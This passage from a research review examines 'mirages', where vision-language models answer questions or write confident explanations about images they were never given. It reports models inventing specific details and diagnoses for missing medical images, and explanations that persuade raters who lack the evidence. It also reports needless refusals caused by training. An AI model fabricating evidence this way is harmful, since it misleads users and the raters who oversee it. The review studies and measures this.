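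Whatever made all three models fail without images is more common among the 240 remaining questions, including misleading wording, great difficulty and mistakes in the answer key. GPT-5.1's 15.4 percent is below the 20 percent expected from random guessing, though the difference is small enough to be chance. A score at that level is a poor measure of how well the model sees. Gururangan and colleagues ran into a related problem with SNLI. If developers removed every contradiction that contains "no", the word would indicate one of the other two labels.

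The results differ on MMMU-Pro, where the three models still score 67 to 73 percent on the 428 questions left after B-Clean removes 1,302 of 1,730. None of the three had answered any of these 428 correctly without the images, so the images must have contributed to many of the right answers. Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy was 68.0 percent before filtering and 68.2 percent after. Asadi and colleagues report that rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks, but the new order of GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro on MMMU-Pro depends on about five questions. They recommend B-Clean only for comparing the models that took part in the filtering.

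A less strict way to filter the questions would be to ask a model each one many times without the image, shuffling the options, and remove only those it answers correctly more often than expected by chance.

### Models released since mid-2026

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, tested 28 models on 1,116 questions about laboratory evidence such as spectra and microscope images. They had already checked for questions that could be answered from the text alone and removed or revised them. Accuracy still fell by only 14.5 percentage points on average when they took the images away, from about 36 to 21 percent. The newest models lost more:

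| Model | With images | Without | Declined because the image was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9% | 31.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.2% | 19.2% | 48.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 37.0% | 12.8% | 51.2% |

GPT-6 Astra's mirage score (37 percent) makes it look much less dependent on text than Gemini 4 Argon (57 percent). Most of that difference comes from Astra's refusals, which count as wrong even though refusing is the better response when a user's upload has failed. Among the questions each model answered without pointing out the missing image, Astra got 38 percent right and Argon 32 percent. Astra may have answered the easier questions, so this doesn't show that it guesses better. It does mean that a mirage score can fall because a model has learned to notice missing images, even if the question text gives away as many answers as before.

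Ahmed and colleagues report that for 46.1 percent of the questions in their ten domains, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image. Like B-Clean, this measure includes every lucky guess.

### Blurring, hiding and swapping the image

Removing the image is the crudest way to take away the evidence, and the result partly depends on what a model does without it. Lotfinia and colleagues tried several replacements for the X-ray on the same questions. With Gaussian noise or a photograph of a cat in its place, the three multimodal models that otherwise used the X-ray said no whenever they answered a question about whether a finding was present. They kept 25 to 41 percent of their correct answers, the ones for which "no" was right. With no image at all, one of them, Qwen3-VL-32B, kept 64 percent, and another, Gemma-4-26B, declined every such question. Accuracy after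 removal therefore depends on both the model's default answer and how often that answer is correct.

Damaging only part of the image keeps the model in a more normal situation. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in a photograph. They blacked out part of the image or mixed it with random noise, which they call blur.

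| Image | Accuracy on POPE, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Intact | 94–98% |
| Half blacked out | 85–89% |
| Three-quarters blacked out | 76–81% |
| Half noise | 78–93% |
| Three-quarters noise | 54–75% |
| None | 50–57% |

They conclude that accuracy is a poor measure of detailed visual understanding, and the table supports that. But the models still needed some of the image. Accuracy with no image was close to chance, so the 76 to 81 percent must come from the quarter of the photograph that was left, where a visible kitchen, for example, is a good clue to a hidden refrigerator.

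Occlusion covers the part of the image that the answer should depend on. When Lan and colleagues blacked out only the object's pixels, Qwen3-VL-32B still answered that the object was present in 90 percent of cases, down from 96 percent. A black patch in the shape of a baseball glove still suggests a glove. When they covered the whole rectangle around the object, which also hid its outline, the figure fell to 74 percent.

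Lotfinia and colleagues hid the region that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. The three multimodal models changed 18 to 34 percent of their correct answers, compared with 3 to 10 percent when a mask of the same size covered a distant corner. The unchanged answers may still have come from the image, because an X-ray often contains signs of a disease outside the marked box. A classifier that had only image features to go on changed just 6 percent of its correct answers. Of two radiologists who took the same test on a smaller set, one changed 38 percent of correct answers and the other 13 percent.

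A swap changes the right answer. Lan and colleagues used an image editor to replace the object with something unrelated. Models had answered yes for 93 percent or more of the original images, and after the swap they answered yes for between 27 and 63 percent, when the right figure was zero. Lotfinia and colleagues swapped in another patient's X-ray, sometimes with the same label for the finding and sometimes with the opposite one. Comparing the two distinguishes a model that reacts to the finding from one that reacts to any change. The three multimodal models changed about half of their correct answers when the label was the opposite (48 to 54 percent) and about a quarter when it was the same. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15 percent when the label was the opposite and 14 percent when it was the same, so its changes had almost nothing to do with the finding.

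Replacing the image with a description tests whether a model can use the same information in words. The test works only if the description wasn't written to include the answer. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) replaces photographs with scene descriptions, charts with data tables, and pictures of mathematics problems with their text. Its audit of the scene descriptions separates 390 whose writers had not seen the question from 110 that someone repaired with the question in view. Without that separation, a high score on descriptions could just mean that the writer had included the answer.

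Researchers can also test how much a result depends on the question's format by changing the question instead of the image. Lan and colleagues added "unknown" as an option. With no image, six of the seven models still never chose it, although two of those six chose it about 80 percent of the time when the image had three-quarters noise. Lotfinia and colleagues reworded their questions as a radiologist might, and the effect of hiding the marked region changed by no more than about five points in any of the three models. With a shorter wording that no longer asked for a one-word answer, LLaVA-Med-7B gave a usable answer in only 1.5 percent of cases. These answers were all "No", because the scoring program had picked the word out of sentences such as "The chest No. is a reference number".

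### Being able to answer without the image and ignoring it

A model that answers a question correctly without the image may still have used the image when it had one. Someone who would guess that the train is on a track can also look at the photograph and see that it is. The output is the same either way, as with the citation for Berlin. *Mirage Probes* (2026), which tries to detect mirages from a model's internal activity, labels each answer by comparing it with the one the model gave without the image. It describes this label as a proxy, because a mirage can't be observed from the output when an image is present.

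Swaps come closer to showing whether a model used the image, because the question and its text prior stay the same while the correct answer changes. If the answers change to match the new label, something in the image caused the change. That may not be the finding itself, because the new X-ray shows a different patient, whose age, posture and medical devices also differ. An answer that stays the same is harder to interpret. The three multimodal models that Lotfinia and colleagues class as using the image kept about half of their originally correct answers after the opposite-label swap, but their accuracy on X-rays is also mediocre. On a balanced set of 200 cases, no system scored above 73 percent, while two radiologists scored 82 and 86 percent. Some of the unchanged answers may therefore come from a model that used the new X-ray but misread it.

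LLaVA-Med-7B is the clearest case of a model ignoring an image it had. With the standard wording, every answer it gave was yes, whichever X-ray it was shown. Its accuracy was 47.9 percent, slightly higher than that of Mistral-Small-4-119B, which did change some answers when the X-ray changed.

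## Explanations written without the evidence

A guessed label has a fair chance of being right because there are only a few to choose from. An explanation should be harder to guess because it has to include something specific about the evidence. The hypothesis-only test by Camburu and colleagues supports this, with 66 of 100 labels right but a score of only 6.83 for explanations.

### Why correct explanations looked like a safeguard

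In one example, the premise is that an adult dressed in black holds a stick, and the hypothesis is that an adult is walking away empty-handed. The pair is labeled a contradiction, and the human explanation is that holding a stick means using one's hands. A network given only the hypothesis may learn that "empty-handed" is typical of contradictions, but it has no information about the stick.

Camburu and colleagues graded the explanations by hand, giving partial credit to entailment explanations that included only some of the necessary reasons. They concluded that explanations were about ten times harder than labels to get right from shortcuts, at least for this architecture. The ratio overstates the difference, because random guessing gets a third of the labels right and almost none of the explanations. A network that got 49 of 100 labels right from shortcuts and guessed the other 51 at random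 would also score 66, so a fairer ratio is about seven.

The explanations were often wrong even when the network had the premise. A network that saw both sentences got 80 of the same 100 labels right, but only about 28 of its explanations for those 80 (34.68 percent) were correct. Adding the premise therefore raised correct labels from 66 to 80 and correct explanations from about 7 to about 28. This supports the researchers' main point that a correct explanation is better evidence that a model used both sentences than a correct label is.

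They then built a system in which one network writes an explanation and a second predicts the label from that explanation alone. They argued that this gives more reason to trust that a correct label comes "for the right reasons". In the best version, 64.27 percent of explanations were correct where the label was right, so the second network often reached the right label from a faulty explanation. A network that read only the human explanations labelled 96.83 percent of pairs correctly, which shows that the wording of an explanation usually reveals its label.

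In the doctoral thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, which recounts these experiments, Camburu (2020) distinguishes correct explanations from faithful ones. Camburu notes that when a network predicts first and explains afterwards, the part that writes the explanation has no access to the classifier's inner workings. Camburu also reports that a model trained on these explanations can generate contradictory statements, for example that there is a dog in an image and that there isn't.

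The safeguard depended on the limits of these networks. They started with pretrained word vectors but otherwise learned to write from this dataset alone, with a vocabulary of about 12,000 words. Given only the hypothesis "A man is sleeping", a model with broad general knowledge might write that nobody can sleep and ride a bicycle at the same time. That would sound reasonable to a reader who didn't know that the premise describes the man cooking. Camburu and colleagues had the premise, so they would have marked the explanation wrong. Their score of 6.83 therefore measures correctness, and a rater without the premise might have given a higher score.

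### Describing images that nobody supplied

Asadi and colleagues built Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions about images that are not provided, with ten questions in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, number plates and floor plans. They sent each question with no further instructions and used GPT-5 to judge whether the response mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither. Averaged over the categories, it was above 60 percent for the frontier models they tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

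GPT-5 saw only the response, so it judged tone. The answer "a church" counts as a mirage just as a description of the nave and pulpit does. Ahmed and colleagues gave the same instructions to the smaller GPT-4o-mini and compared its judgments with human labels. Humans agreed with only 48 percent of its mirage labels. But their test included real images that didn't match the question, so the judge could mistake a confident, accurate description of such an image for a mirage. That mistake can't happen in Phantom-0, where there is no image.

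Instructions that are common in evaluations raised mirage rates. When Asadi and colleagues told models to base their statements "on the visual evidence in the data", most had mirage rates of 90 to 100 percent. The instruction is a request for grounded answers, but it also implies that there is something to look at. Adding a line that gave the number of attachments as one also raised the rates. The line had the same effect in the companies' consumer apps, which otherwise reported the missing image more often.

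The invented details are specific. When a tissue slide was missing, GPT-5 identified the tissue as kidney and cited its filtering units, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified it as heart muscle and cited its branching fibres. Gemini-3-Pro counted exactly 98 people in a missing photograph of a crowd. These examples don't show whether the models would give more details, or more convincing ones, if they had an image.

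Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common outcomes, but diseases were more common in total. These diseases included heart attacks and melanoma, which need urgent treatment. The prompt may account for part of this skew, since the researchers asked for a "final diagnosis" of an image of "my" skin mole or "my" chest X-ray, and people with a worrying symptom are more likely to have such an image. They also stated in the prompt that there was one attachment.

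### The text-only radiology model

Asadi and colleagues make the boldest claim about ungrounded explanations. They trained a text-only model on ReXVQA's chest X-ray questions, and in their introduction they call its explanations "indistinguishable from human-written ground-truth". Later they write, more cautiously, that the explanations are comparable to the reference explanations and in some cases indistinguishable from them. In the methods section, they explain how they trained the model and scored its answers, but they describe no comparison of explanations. They report no measure of similarity and no raters who judged the explanations without knowing their source.

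Humans didn't write the reference explanations either. GPT-4o turned radiologists' reports into bullet points, and then into multiple-choice questions with answers and explanations (Pal, Lee and colleagues, *ReXVQA*, 2025). Radiologists reviewed 100 of every 1,000 questions, checking the clarity of the explanations among other things. GPT-4o worked only from the reports, so it hadn't seen the X-rays either, though the radiologists who wrote the reports had. In an early sample of 120 questions, reviewers found that 3.3 percent included findings that the reports didn't mention.

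The claimed resemblance is therefore between the writing of two language models, one fine-tuned on the other's questions and answers. The text-only model's lead over radiologists is also only in answers. Pal and colleagues had three radiology residents read 200 cases and scored their choices, which were right 66, 70 and 77 percent of the time. The text-only model's explanations may well be convincing, as GPT-5's invented X-ray report is, but this study doesn't test whether a radiologist could tell them from explanations by someone who had seen the X-ray.

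### Answering about the likeliest image

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to a gap in training. The training loss scores a model's answers to questions that come with their proper images. If no training example has a missing image, the loss is the same whatever the model would do without one. They then suppose that the model fills this gap by averaging over the images that its training data make likely:

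p(a | q, no image) = Σ p(a | q, v) × p̂(v | q), summed over possible images v

Here p(a | q, v) is the probability that the model gives answer a to question q about image v, and p̂(v | q) is how likely that image is to accompany the question. If one image is far more likely than the rest, the model answers roughly as if it had been shown that image. For "Is the train on a track?", the most likely image might be a train at a station, so the model would say yes and could also describe the platform. Imputation is the statistical term for filling in missing data with likely values in this way.

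The theory would also explain the skew towards disease, since people tend to collect and publish images that show something noteworthy. Gemini-3-Pro's range of diagnoses fits an average over many likely images better than it fits the single most likely image.

Experiments on an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, support the first part of this account. Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned it only on questions with their proper images, then tested it with blank and wrong ones. The share of mirages rose from 45 to 96 percent. When they added training examples that paired a blank image with a refusal, mirages disappeared on blank images but stayed at 92 percent on wrong ones. So the model's behaviour depended heavily on which cases its training had covered. The imputation remains an assumption, because the experiments measured the model's responses, not whether it represents a likely image internally.

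### Teaching models to decline

Following this theory, Ahmed and colleagues add the missing cases to the training data, a remedy they call support completion. Each of 3,000 training questions appears four times: with its own image, with a black image, with a wrong image of the same kind (such as another patient's chest X-ray) and with a wrong image from another domain. The model learns to answer in the first case and decline in the other three. In a separate, earlier stage, they train the component that passes image information to the language model. It learns to match each question to the right image out of five.

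They applied this method to ten open models, some of them more than once, for 15 training runs in all. On 1,000 new questions, the share of mirages on blank and wrong images fell from between 45 and 88 percent to between 3 and 18 percent. The judge was GPT-5.5, which also received a caption of the image that the model had been shown. It was more accurate than the judge that saw only the response, but a comparison with human labels suggests that it still overcounts mirages. The averages for four runs with Qwen2.5-VL-7B show where the method works and what it costs:

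| Image shown | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Mirages | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, from another domain | Mirages | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, of the same kind | Mirages | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right | Needless refusals | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Needless refusals ranged from 3.5 to 25.0 percent across the four runs, and the runs with the fewest mirages had the most refusals. The problem was worst in one run with InternVL3-8B, which had mirages in only 2.9 percent of cases but refused 44.3 percent of questions with the right image. Its accuracy on all questions with the right image fell from 52.9 percent before training to 35.9 percent after. Developers can adjust the balance between mirages and refusals after training by making the first word of a refusal less likely. In one run with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this cut needless refusals from 29 to 10 percent, with mirages at about 10 percent.

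General practice in refusing didn't help much. When Ahmed and colleagues replaced the blank and wrong images with unanswerable questions about valid images, mirages stayed at 77 percent. The model seems to need examples in which a blank or wrong image is the reason to decline.

The third row of the table is the most relevant to explanations. A model can spot a black square without reading the question, but to reject another patient's X-ray, it has to compare the image with the question. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still failed to do this in about a quarter of cases. Even a model that always declined correctly could write ungrounded explanations when given the right image, because the training only rewards it for checking that the image fits. Later preference training could also weaken the habit of declining, because a rater without the image can't tell a justified refusal from a needless one.

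### What the text reveals and what the model's internals reveal

When a model does answer, a reader may have only the text to go on. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, compared ways to detect that an image was blank or didn't belong with the question. Their 19,004 test items cover ten domains, and three-quarters have a blank or wrong image. With an ordinary prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 showed no uncertainty on about 76 percent of the items with a blank or wrong image, and GPT-5.4 on about 97 percent. The published rates, 57.3 and 72.6 percent, are lower because they are percentages of all items, including those with valid images, so they can't exceed 75 percent.

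The table gives each detector's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen valid item above a randomly chosen invalid one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. The detectors ran on different subsets of the items, so small differences in AUROC mean little.

| What the detector uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Consistency of answers when the question is rephrased | 0.550 |
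| Variation in meaning across repeated answers | 0.606 |
| Variation in wording across repeated answers | 0.635 |
| The model's own verdict on whether the image fits | 0.824 |
| The model's internal activations | 0.813–0.903, depending on the layer |
| A separate program that compares image and question | 0.908 |

The first three detectors do little better than chance. Miah and colleagues argue that generated text can't recover evidence that was never in the input. Their results support a narrower conclusion, because these detectors measure how much the answers vary and don't examine what an explanation says. A model's answers can evidently be about as stable when the image is missing or wrong as when it is the right one.

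The separate program does well because it has the image, as a rater with the evidence would. But it only checks whether the image and question match, and even that can be difficult. On ReXVQA, a similar program that Miah and colleagues built scored 0.497 at telling the right chest X-ray from another patient's, no better than chance.

*Mirage Probes* tackles the harder problem of detecting when a model had the right image but didn't use it. It labels an answer "mirage-like" if the model gives the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if the model, without the image, says it can't see one or expresses uncertainty because the image is missing. The study discards most other cases as ambiguous. It then trains probes, simple classifiers that predict the label from a model's internal activations.

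Many clues in the text that are unrelated to image use, such as the question's topic, could reveal the label. To reduce these clues, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times and looked for pairs of versions that produced one answer of each type about the same image. They compared probes trained on these matched pairs with probes trained on all labelled examples. They also trained a classifier on only the words of the answer. The table shows the range of accuracy for Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL on three benchmarks, separately and combined. Chance accuracy is about 50 percent.

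| Classifier | Trained on matched pairs | Trained on all examples |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations with the image | 57–75% | 57–73% |
| Probe on the change in activations when the image is added | 71–97% | 57–98% |
| Words of the answer only | 45–67% | 68–82% |

With matched pairs, the probes beat the word classifier in nearly every comparison, and the researchers conclude that the probes detect more than surface wording. When all examples were included, the word classifier beat the basic probe on every benchmark for both models. So the text contains clues to the label, though they may come from the type of question rather than from whether the model used the image. One clue is tone. On radiology questions, mirage-like answers contained hedging phrases less often than the others, by 22 percentage points for Ovis and 14 for Qwen, so raters who prefer a confident tone would tend to favour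 them. On the academic questions of MMMU-Pro, however, Qwen's mirage-like answers contained hedging phrases more often, by 8 percentage points.

The labels are the weakest part of the study. An answer counts as mirage-like even if the model used the image but would have given the same answer without it. A model that reports that it can't see a missing image may also fail to use one that is there. The probes were much less accurate with two other labelling schemes the researchers tried. The highest accuracies are also the least surprising, because the label and the second probe are both based on comparing what happens with and without the image. The datasets are small too, with 164 matched examples for Ovis and 738 for Qwen.

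*Mirage Probes* also proposes two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text and ignores the image. In the other, it forms a false image internally and answers from that. The main support for this is that the probes trained on matched pairs work best on VQA-RAD, where the wording of the questions gives little help with the answers. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis, which they could test by altering the supposed internal image and checking whether the answer changes. If they are right, a model that describes its own false image faithfully reports where its answer came from, even though nothing in that report came from the evidence.

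## Experiments on people who rate explanations with and without the evidence

Preference training favours ungrounded explanations only if raters like them. Marasović and colleagues tested whether they do in a 2020 experiment that covered all four conditions of the two-by-two design. No one appears to have published a repeat of it with a current model.

### Four cells with GPT-2

They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, to write rationales for three datasets. VCR has questions about scenes from films, such as why one person is pointing at another. E-SNLI-VE is the visual entailment dataset with the jumping dog, and VQA-E adds rationales to ordinary questions about photographs. Besides the text-only version, they trained six that received information from separate vision programs. Each received a list of objects, a description of the main activity, or guesses about what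 people intend and what happens before and after, either as words or as numerical vectors.

Three crowdworkers rated each rationale, on 244 items from VCR and 250 from each of the other datasets. Each worker judged whether the rationale supported the answer, first without the image and then with it. Because everyone followed this order, some workers may have stuck to their first verdict, which would make the image seem to matter less than it does. Others may have felt expected to change their verdict, which would make the image seem to matter more.

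The table shows the percentage of judgments that were "yes" or "weak yes". The best image-fed model is the one that scored highest when raters could see the image. The averages over all six image-fed models were calculated from the published scores.

| Dataset | Source of the rationale | Raters without the image | Raters with the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-E | Text-only model | 68.3 | 47.2 |
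| | Best image-fed model | 69.5 | 63.3 |
| | Average image-fed model | 68.5 | 56.0 |
| | Human | 64.3 | 66.5 |
| E-SNLI-VE, contradictions | Text-only model | 74.5 | 46.8 |
| | Best image-fed model | 70.0 | 61.0 |
| | Average image-fed model | 71.4 | 55.6 |
| | Human | 79.6 | 80.8 |
| E-SNLI-VE, entailments | Text-only model | 46.3 | 46.8 |
| | Best image-fed model | 38.6 | 38.1 |
| | Average image-fed model | 35.5 | 34.6 |
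| | Human | 74.3 | 77.0 |
| VCR | Text-only model | 70.6 | 53.1 |
| | Best image-fed model | 73.9 | 60.9 |
| | Average image-fed model | 73.9 | 54.7 |
| | Human | 90.7 | 87.2 |

On VQA-E, raters who couldn't see the image scored the text-only model's rationales above the human ones, 68.3 to 64.3. When raters could see the image, the text-only rationales scored 47.2 and the human ones 66.5. The best model given the image led the text-only model by 1.2 points when the image was hidden from raters and by 16.1 when it was visible. Access to the image improved the model's rationales, but raters who couldn't see the image gave almost no credit for the improvement.

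The contrast is just as strong for contradictions. The best image-fed model trailed the text-only one by 4.5 points when raters couldn't see the image and led by 14.1 when they could. Marasović and colleagues explain this using the example hypothesis that a woman is texting. GPT-2 can easily name something she couldn't do while texting, but only the photograph shows what she is doing instead.

Entailments are an exception to the pattern, because image information made the rationales worse whether or not raters saw the image. The researchers attribute this to human rationales based on captions, like the one about the jumping dog.

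The results on VCR are mixed. The best image-fed model led by 3.3 points when raters couldn't see the image and 7.8 when they could, but two of the other variants led by more when the image was hidden. The one with the larger hidden-image lead, 10.5 points compared with 6.7 when the image was shown, received vectors from VisualComet, the program that guesses intentions and events. VisualComet is built on GPT-2, and its training images come from the same film sources as VCR. It may have made the rationales more sensible about people in general, which raters can appreciate without seeing the scene. If so, the models being compared differed in more than their access to the evidence.

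### Chance, selection and an old model

Some of these gaps are small enough to be due to chance. With three ratings on each of 250 items, the standard error of a gap between two models is roughly 2.5 to 4.5 points, depending on how much raters of the same item agree. A gap is convincing only if it is at least about twice its standard error. The 16.1-point lead is well above that threshold, but the 1.2-point lead and the four-point lead of text-only rationales over human ones on VQA-E can't be distinguished from zero. The percentages for contradictions imply only 111 items, so the 4.5-point deficit there could also be zero.

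Picking the best of six models after seeing the scores exaggerates its lead, but averaging across models avoids this. When raters get the image, the average lead over the text-only model rises from 0.2 points to 8.8 on VQA-E and from −3.1 to 8.7 on contradictions. These increases are a little over half the size of those for the best model. On VCR, however, the average lead shrinks from 3.3 points to 1.5.

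A developer choosing a model for VQA-E from ratings made without the image would have picked the one using VisualComet vectors, which scored 76.5 percent, 12 points above the human rationales. When raters could see the image, that model scored 54.9 percent, more than eight points below the best model.

The human rationales in VQA-E are a weak standard of comparison because a program extracted them from image captions, so they often describe the scene without arguing for the answer. VCR is the only dataset where people wrote rationales for the exact question and image. Its human rationales beat the text-only model by 20 points even when raters couldn't see the image, so raters without the evidence evidently don't approve of everything.

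The workers also rated one rationale at a time instead of choosing between two. Suppose raters choose a rationale they approve of over one they don't, and choose at random when they approve of both or neither. On VQA-E, the best model that received the image would then win 50.6 percent of comparisons when raters can't see the image and 58.1 percent when they can. Real raters would break many of those ties by tone, length or detail, and their choices can't be predicted from this experiment.

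A current text-only model would write more convincing guesses than GPT-2, and a current multimodal model would extract far more information from the image. The experiment also did not require its models to justify a wrong answer. These differences could widen or narrow the gaps.

### A more favourable reading

Marasović and colleagues draw a more encouraging conclusion from the same scores. They reasoned that if the datasets contained wording that let a model ignore the image, the text-only model should have scored well whether or not raters saw the image. Its scores fell sharply on VCR, VQA-E and contradictions when raters saw the image, so they conclude that it could not write visually convincing rationales from such wording. This conclusion is sound for those datasets and that model, and it is compatible with raters failing to notice the problem when they can't see the image.

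They also say that image-fed models scored higher than the text-only model even when raters couldn't see the image, because a rationale that fits the image usually makes sense on its own. If this held generally, raters without the evidence would still reward models for using it. It holds for the top-scoring image-fed model on VCR, VQA-E and contradictions. But across those three sets, only 10 of the 18 image-fed scores beat the text-only one, about as many as expected by chance.

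In *On Advances in Text Generation from Images Beyond Captioning*, Palaskar, Bhagia and colleagues (2022) repeated half of the design with T5, a text model about twice the size of the GPT-2 version. Raters always had the image. The models produced their own answers, and raters judged explanations only when the answer was right. Scores run from 0 to 100, with partial credit for the two weak options.

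| Dataset | No image information | With image information, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| VCR | 15.6 | 19.6–21.0 |
| E-SNLI-VE | 65.4 | 65.2–66.6 |
| VQA-X | 70.8 | 75.5–76.4 |

Giving raters the evidence doesn't guarantee that they will prefer the grounded explanation. On E-SNLI-VE, raters who could check the image saw little or no difference between the text-only model's explanations and those of models given the image. Restricting the ratings to correct answers probably helped the text-only model. On VQA-X, a set of questions about photographs, it answered only 43.4 percent correctly, compared with 72 to 75 percent for the models given the image. The questions it answered correctly were likely the easy ones to guess, and a guessed explanation has a good chance of being true for those questions.

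### Visual fidelity

Marasović and colleagues also asked workers whether each rationale mentioned anything that was neither visible nor likely to be present in the scene. They measured visual fidelity as the share of rationales without such content. On VQA-E, it was 52.4 percent for the text-only model, 71.5 percent for the best model given the image, and 89.2 percent for the human rationales. Raters who had the image tended to approve of rationales with high fidelity, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.78 on VCR, VQA-E and contradictions for the models given the image.

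Half of the text-only rationales passed this test although the model had no image. The test's wording makes passing easier because it allows anything likely to be in the scene. When workers marked individual nouns that didn't belong, they left about three-quarters of the text-only model's nouns unmarked on each of those three sets. Fidelity therefore measures whether a rationale fits the image, and a model can write one that fits by guessing well.

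*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) scores explanations automatically. GPT-4o turns the visual details in an explanation into yes-or-no questions, and a model that has the image answers them. The score is the share of yes answers. Three experts checked 210 of the questions and found that about 95 percent were properly based on the image and explanation. About 95 percent of the answers were also correct.

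He and colleagues then used the score to help people who couldn't see the image. Several groups of 30 participants judged whether LLaVA-v1.5-7B, which was given the images, had answered questions about photographs correctly. The researchers chose 50 questions that the model had answered correctly and 50 that it had not. The control group saw the question, the answer and the explanation.

| What participants saw besides the answer and explanation | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
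|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.7% | 14.0% |
| A random score | 50.7% | 18.0% |
| The fidelity score | 58.7% | 10.0% |
| A list of details that passed or failed the check | 45.3% | 11.3% |

Showing the score alone barely helped with wrong answers, and even a random number made people more cautious. The list worked better, perhaps because participants learned something about the image from it. Multiplying the fidelity score by a measure of how well the explanation ruled out other answers also cut acceptance of wrong answers to 45.3 percent. The control group could partly tell right answers from wrong ones, since their responses imply that they accepted about 79 percent of right answers and 61 percent of wrong ones. But all the explanations came from a model that had the image, so the study can't show whether people would have rated a text-only model's explanations lower.

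### What an explanation does to belief

In a follow-up, He and colleagues showed participants the answer alone before adding the explanation. Pooled over seven groups who judged the same kind of question, the share of "unsure" responses fell from 71 to 24 percent when the explanation appeared, but accuracy among those who gave a verdict rose only from 59 to 61 percent. This comparison slightly understates how much explanations improve accuracy, because people who decide from the answer alone have probably picked the easier questions.

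Commonsense questions allow a cleaner test of persuasion because there is no hidden image and raters can rely on their own knowledge. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025; first titled *Everything is Plausible*) used 100 questions from two benchmarks, Social IQA and CommonsenseQA, and paired each with its correct answer and one wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote one rationale for each answer and one against it. One question asked where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The rationale for "bedroom" was that a bedroom is a private space, and the rationale against it was that many households share bedrooms. Such rationales add no facts about the case and only point to circumstances that might hold.

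Palta and colleagues collected 3,000 ratings on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), five for each answer under each arrangement of rationales. The ratings without a rationale come from an earlier study.

| Benchmark | Answer | No rationale | Supporting | Opposing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQA | Right | 4.10 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| | Wrong | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
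| CommonsenseQA | Right | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| | Wrong | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

Supporting rationales made wrong answers seem more plausible and, surprisingly, right answers less plausible. When every answer came with a supporting rationale, as a model's answers usually do, the plausibility gap between right and wrong answers shrank from 1.76 to 1.03 points on Social IQA and from 1.94 to 1.05 on CommonsenseQA. The researchers suggest that arguing for an obvious answer makes people doubt it, as if it were merely plausible.

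Another possibility is that the new raters used the middle of the scale more than the earlier ones did. Comparing supporting with opposing rationales avoids this problem because the new raters gave all of those ratings. For wrong answers, the ratings with supporting and opposing rationales differed by 0.96 points on Social IQA and 0.90 on CommonsenseQA. Length had almost no linear relationship with the size of the change, so longer text alone doesn't explain the effect. However, the raters judged how plausible the answers were and weren't asked which rationale they preferred.

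People resist a wrong explanation better when they can read the source. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowdworkers checked claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some saw ten Wikipedia passages, some saw an explanation ChatGPT wrote from those passages, and some saw only the claim.

| Shown with the claim | Accuracy overall | When ChatGPT's explanation was right | When it was wrong |
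|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

People who saw only explanations were as accurate on average as people who saw only the passages, and took 1.01 minutes per claim instead of 2.53. But when the explanation was wrong, they were less accurate than people who had no help. Participants often said that an explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted from the passages, even if the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Another group, who saw both the passages and the explanation, relied less on wrong explanations but was no more accurate overall than people who saw only the passages.

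Goyal, Briakou and colleagues (2023), in *What Else Do I Need to Know?*, found a similar effect for answers without explanations. Their participants saw a passage that left out a fact needed to check the answer. For example, the answer might name an actress as the non-Swedish star of a film, and the passage would not mention that she is Swedish. Adding the missing fact lowered agreement with wrong answers from 61 to 47 percent and left agreement with right answers at about 88 percent. It also made people more confident, including when they were mistaken.

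### Raters who can check but still miss things

In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) showed 160 raters photographs and computer-drawn scenes in colour but gave the models the same images in greyscale. The raters didn't know about the difference. The researchers used only questions that the models got right in colour and wrong in greyscale. The models still named colours. One explained a wrong answer by referring to "a large yellow shiny cylinder", though it must have guessed the colour.

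Half of the participants saw explanations and half saw only answers. Those who saw explanations rated the greyscale models higher on every ability, including colour recognition, which the experiment had disabled. Their average rating for colour recognition was between 1.9 and 2.4 on a five-point scale, compared with between 1.7 and 1.8 among those who saw only answers. The ratings were still well below the midpoint because participants could see that the answers were wrong.

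In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) showed chest X-rays to 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read them but weren't radiologists. An AI suggested one finding per X-ray and was right 70 percent of the time. Participants saw its suggestion alone, with a written explanation, with a heat map of the image regions that influenced it, or with both. Written explanations made participants rely on the AI too much, but less so when the heat map was added.

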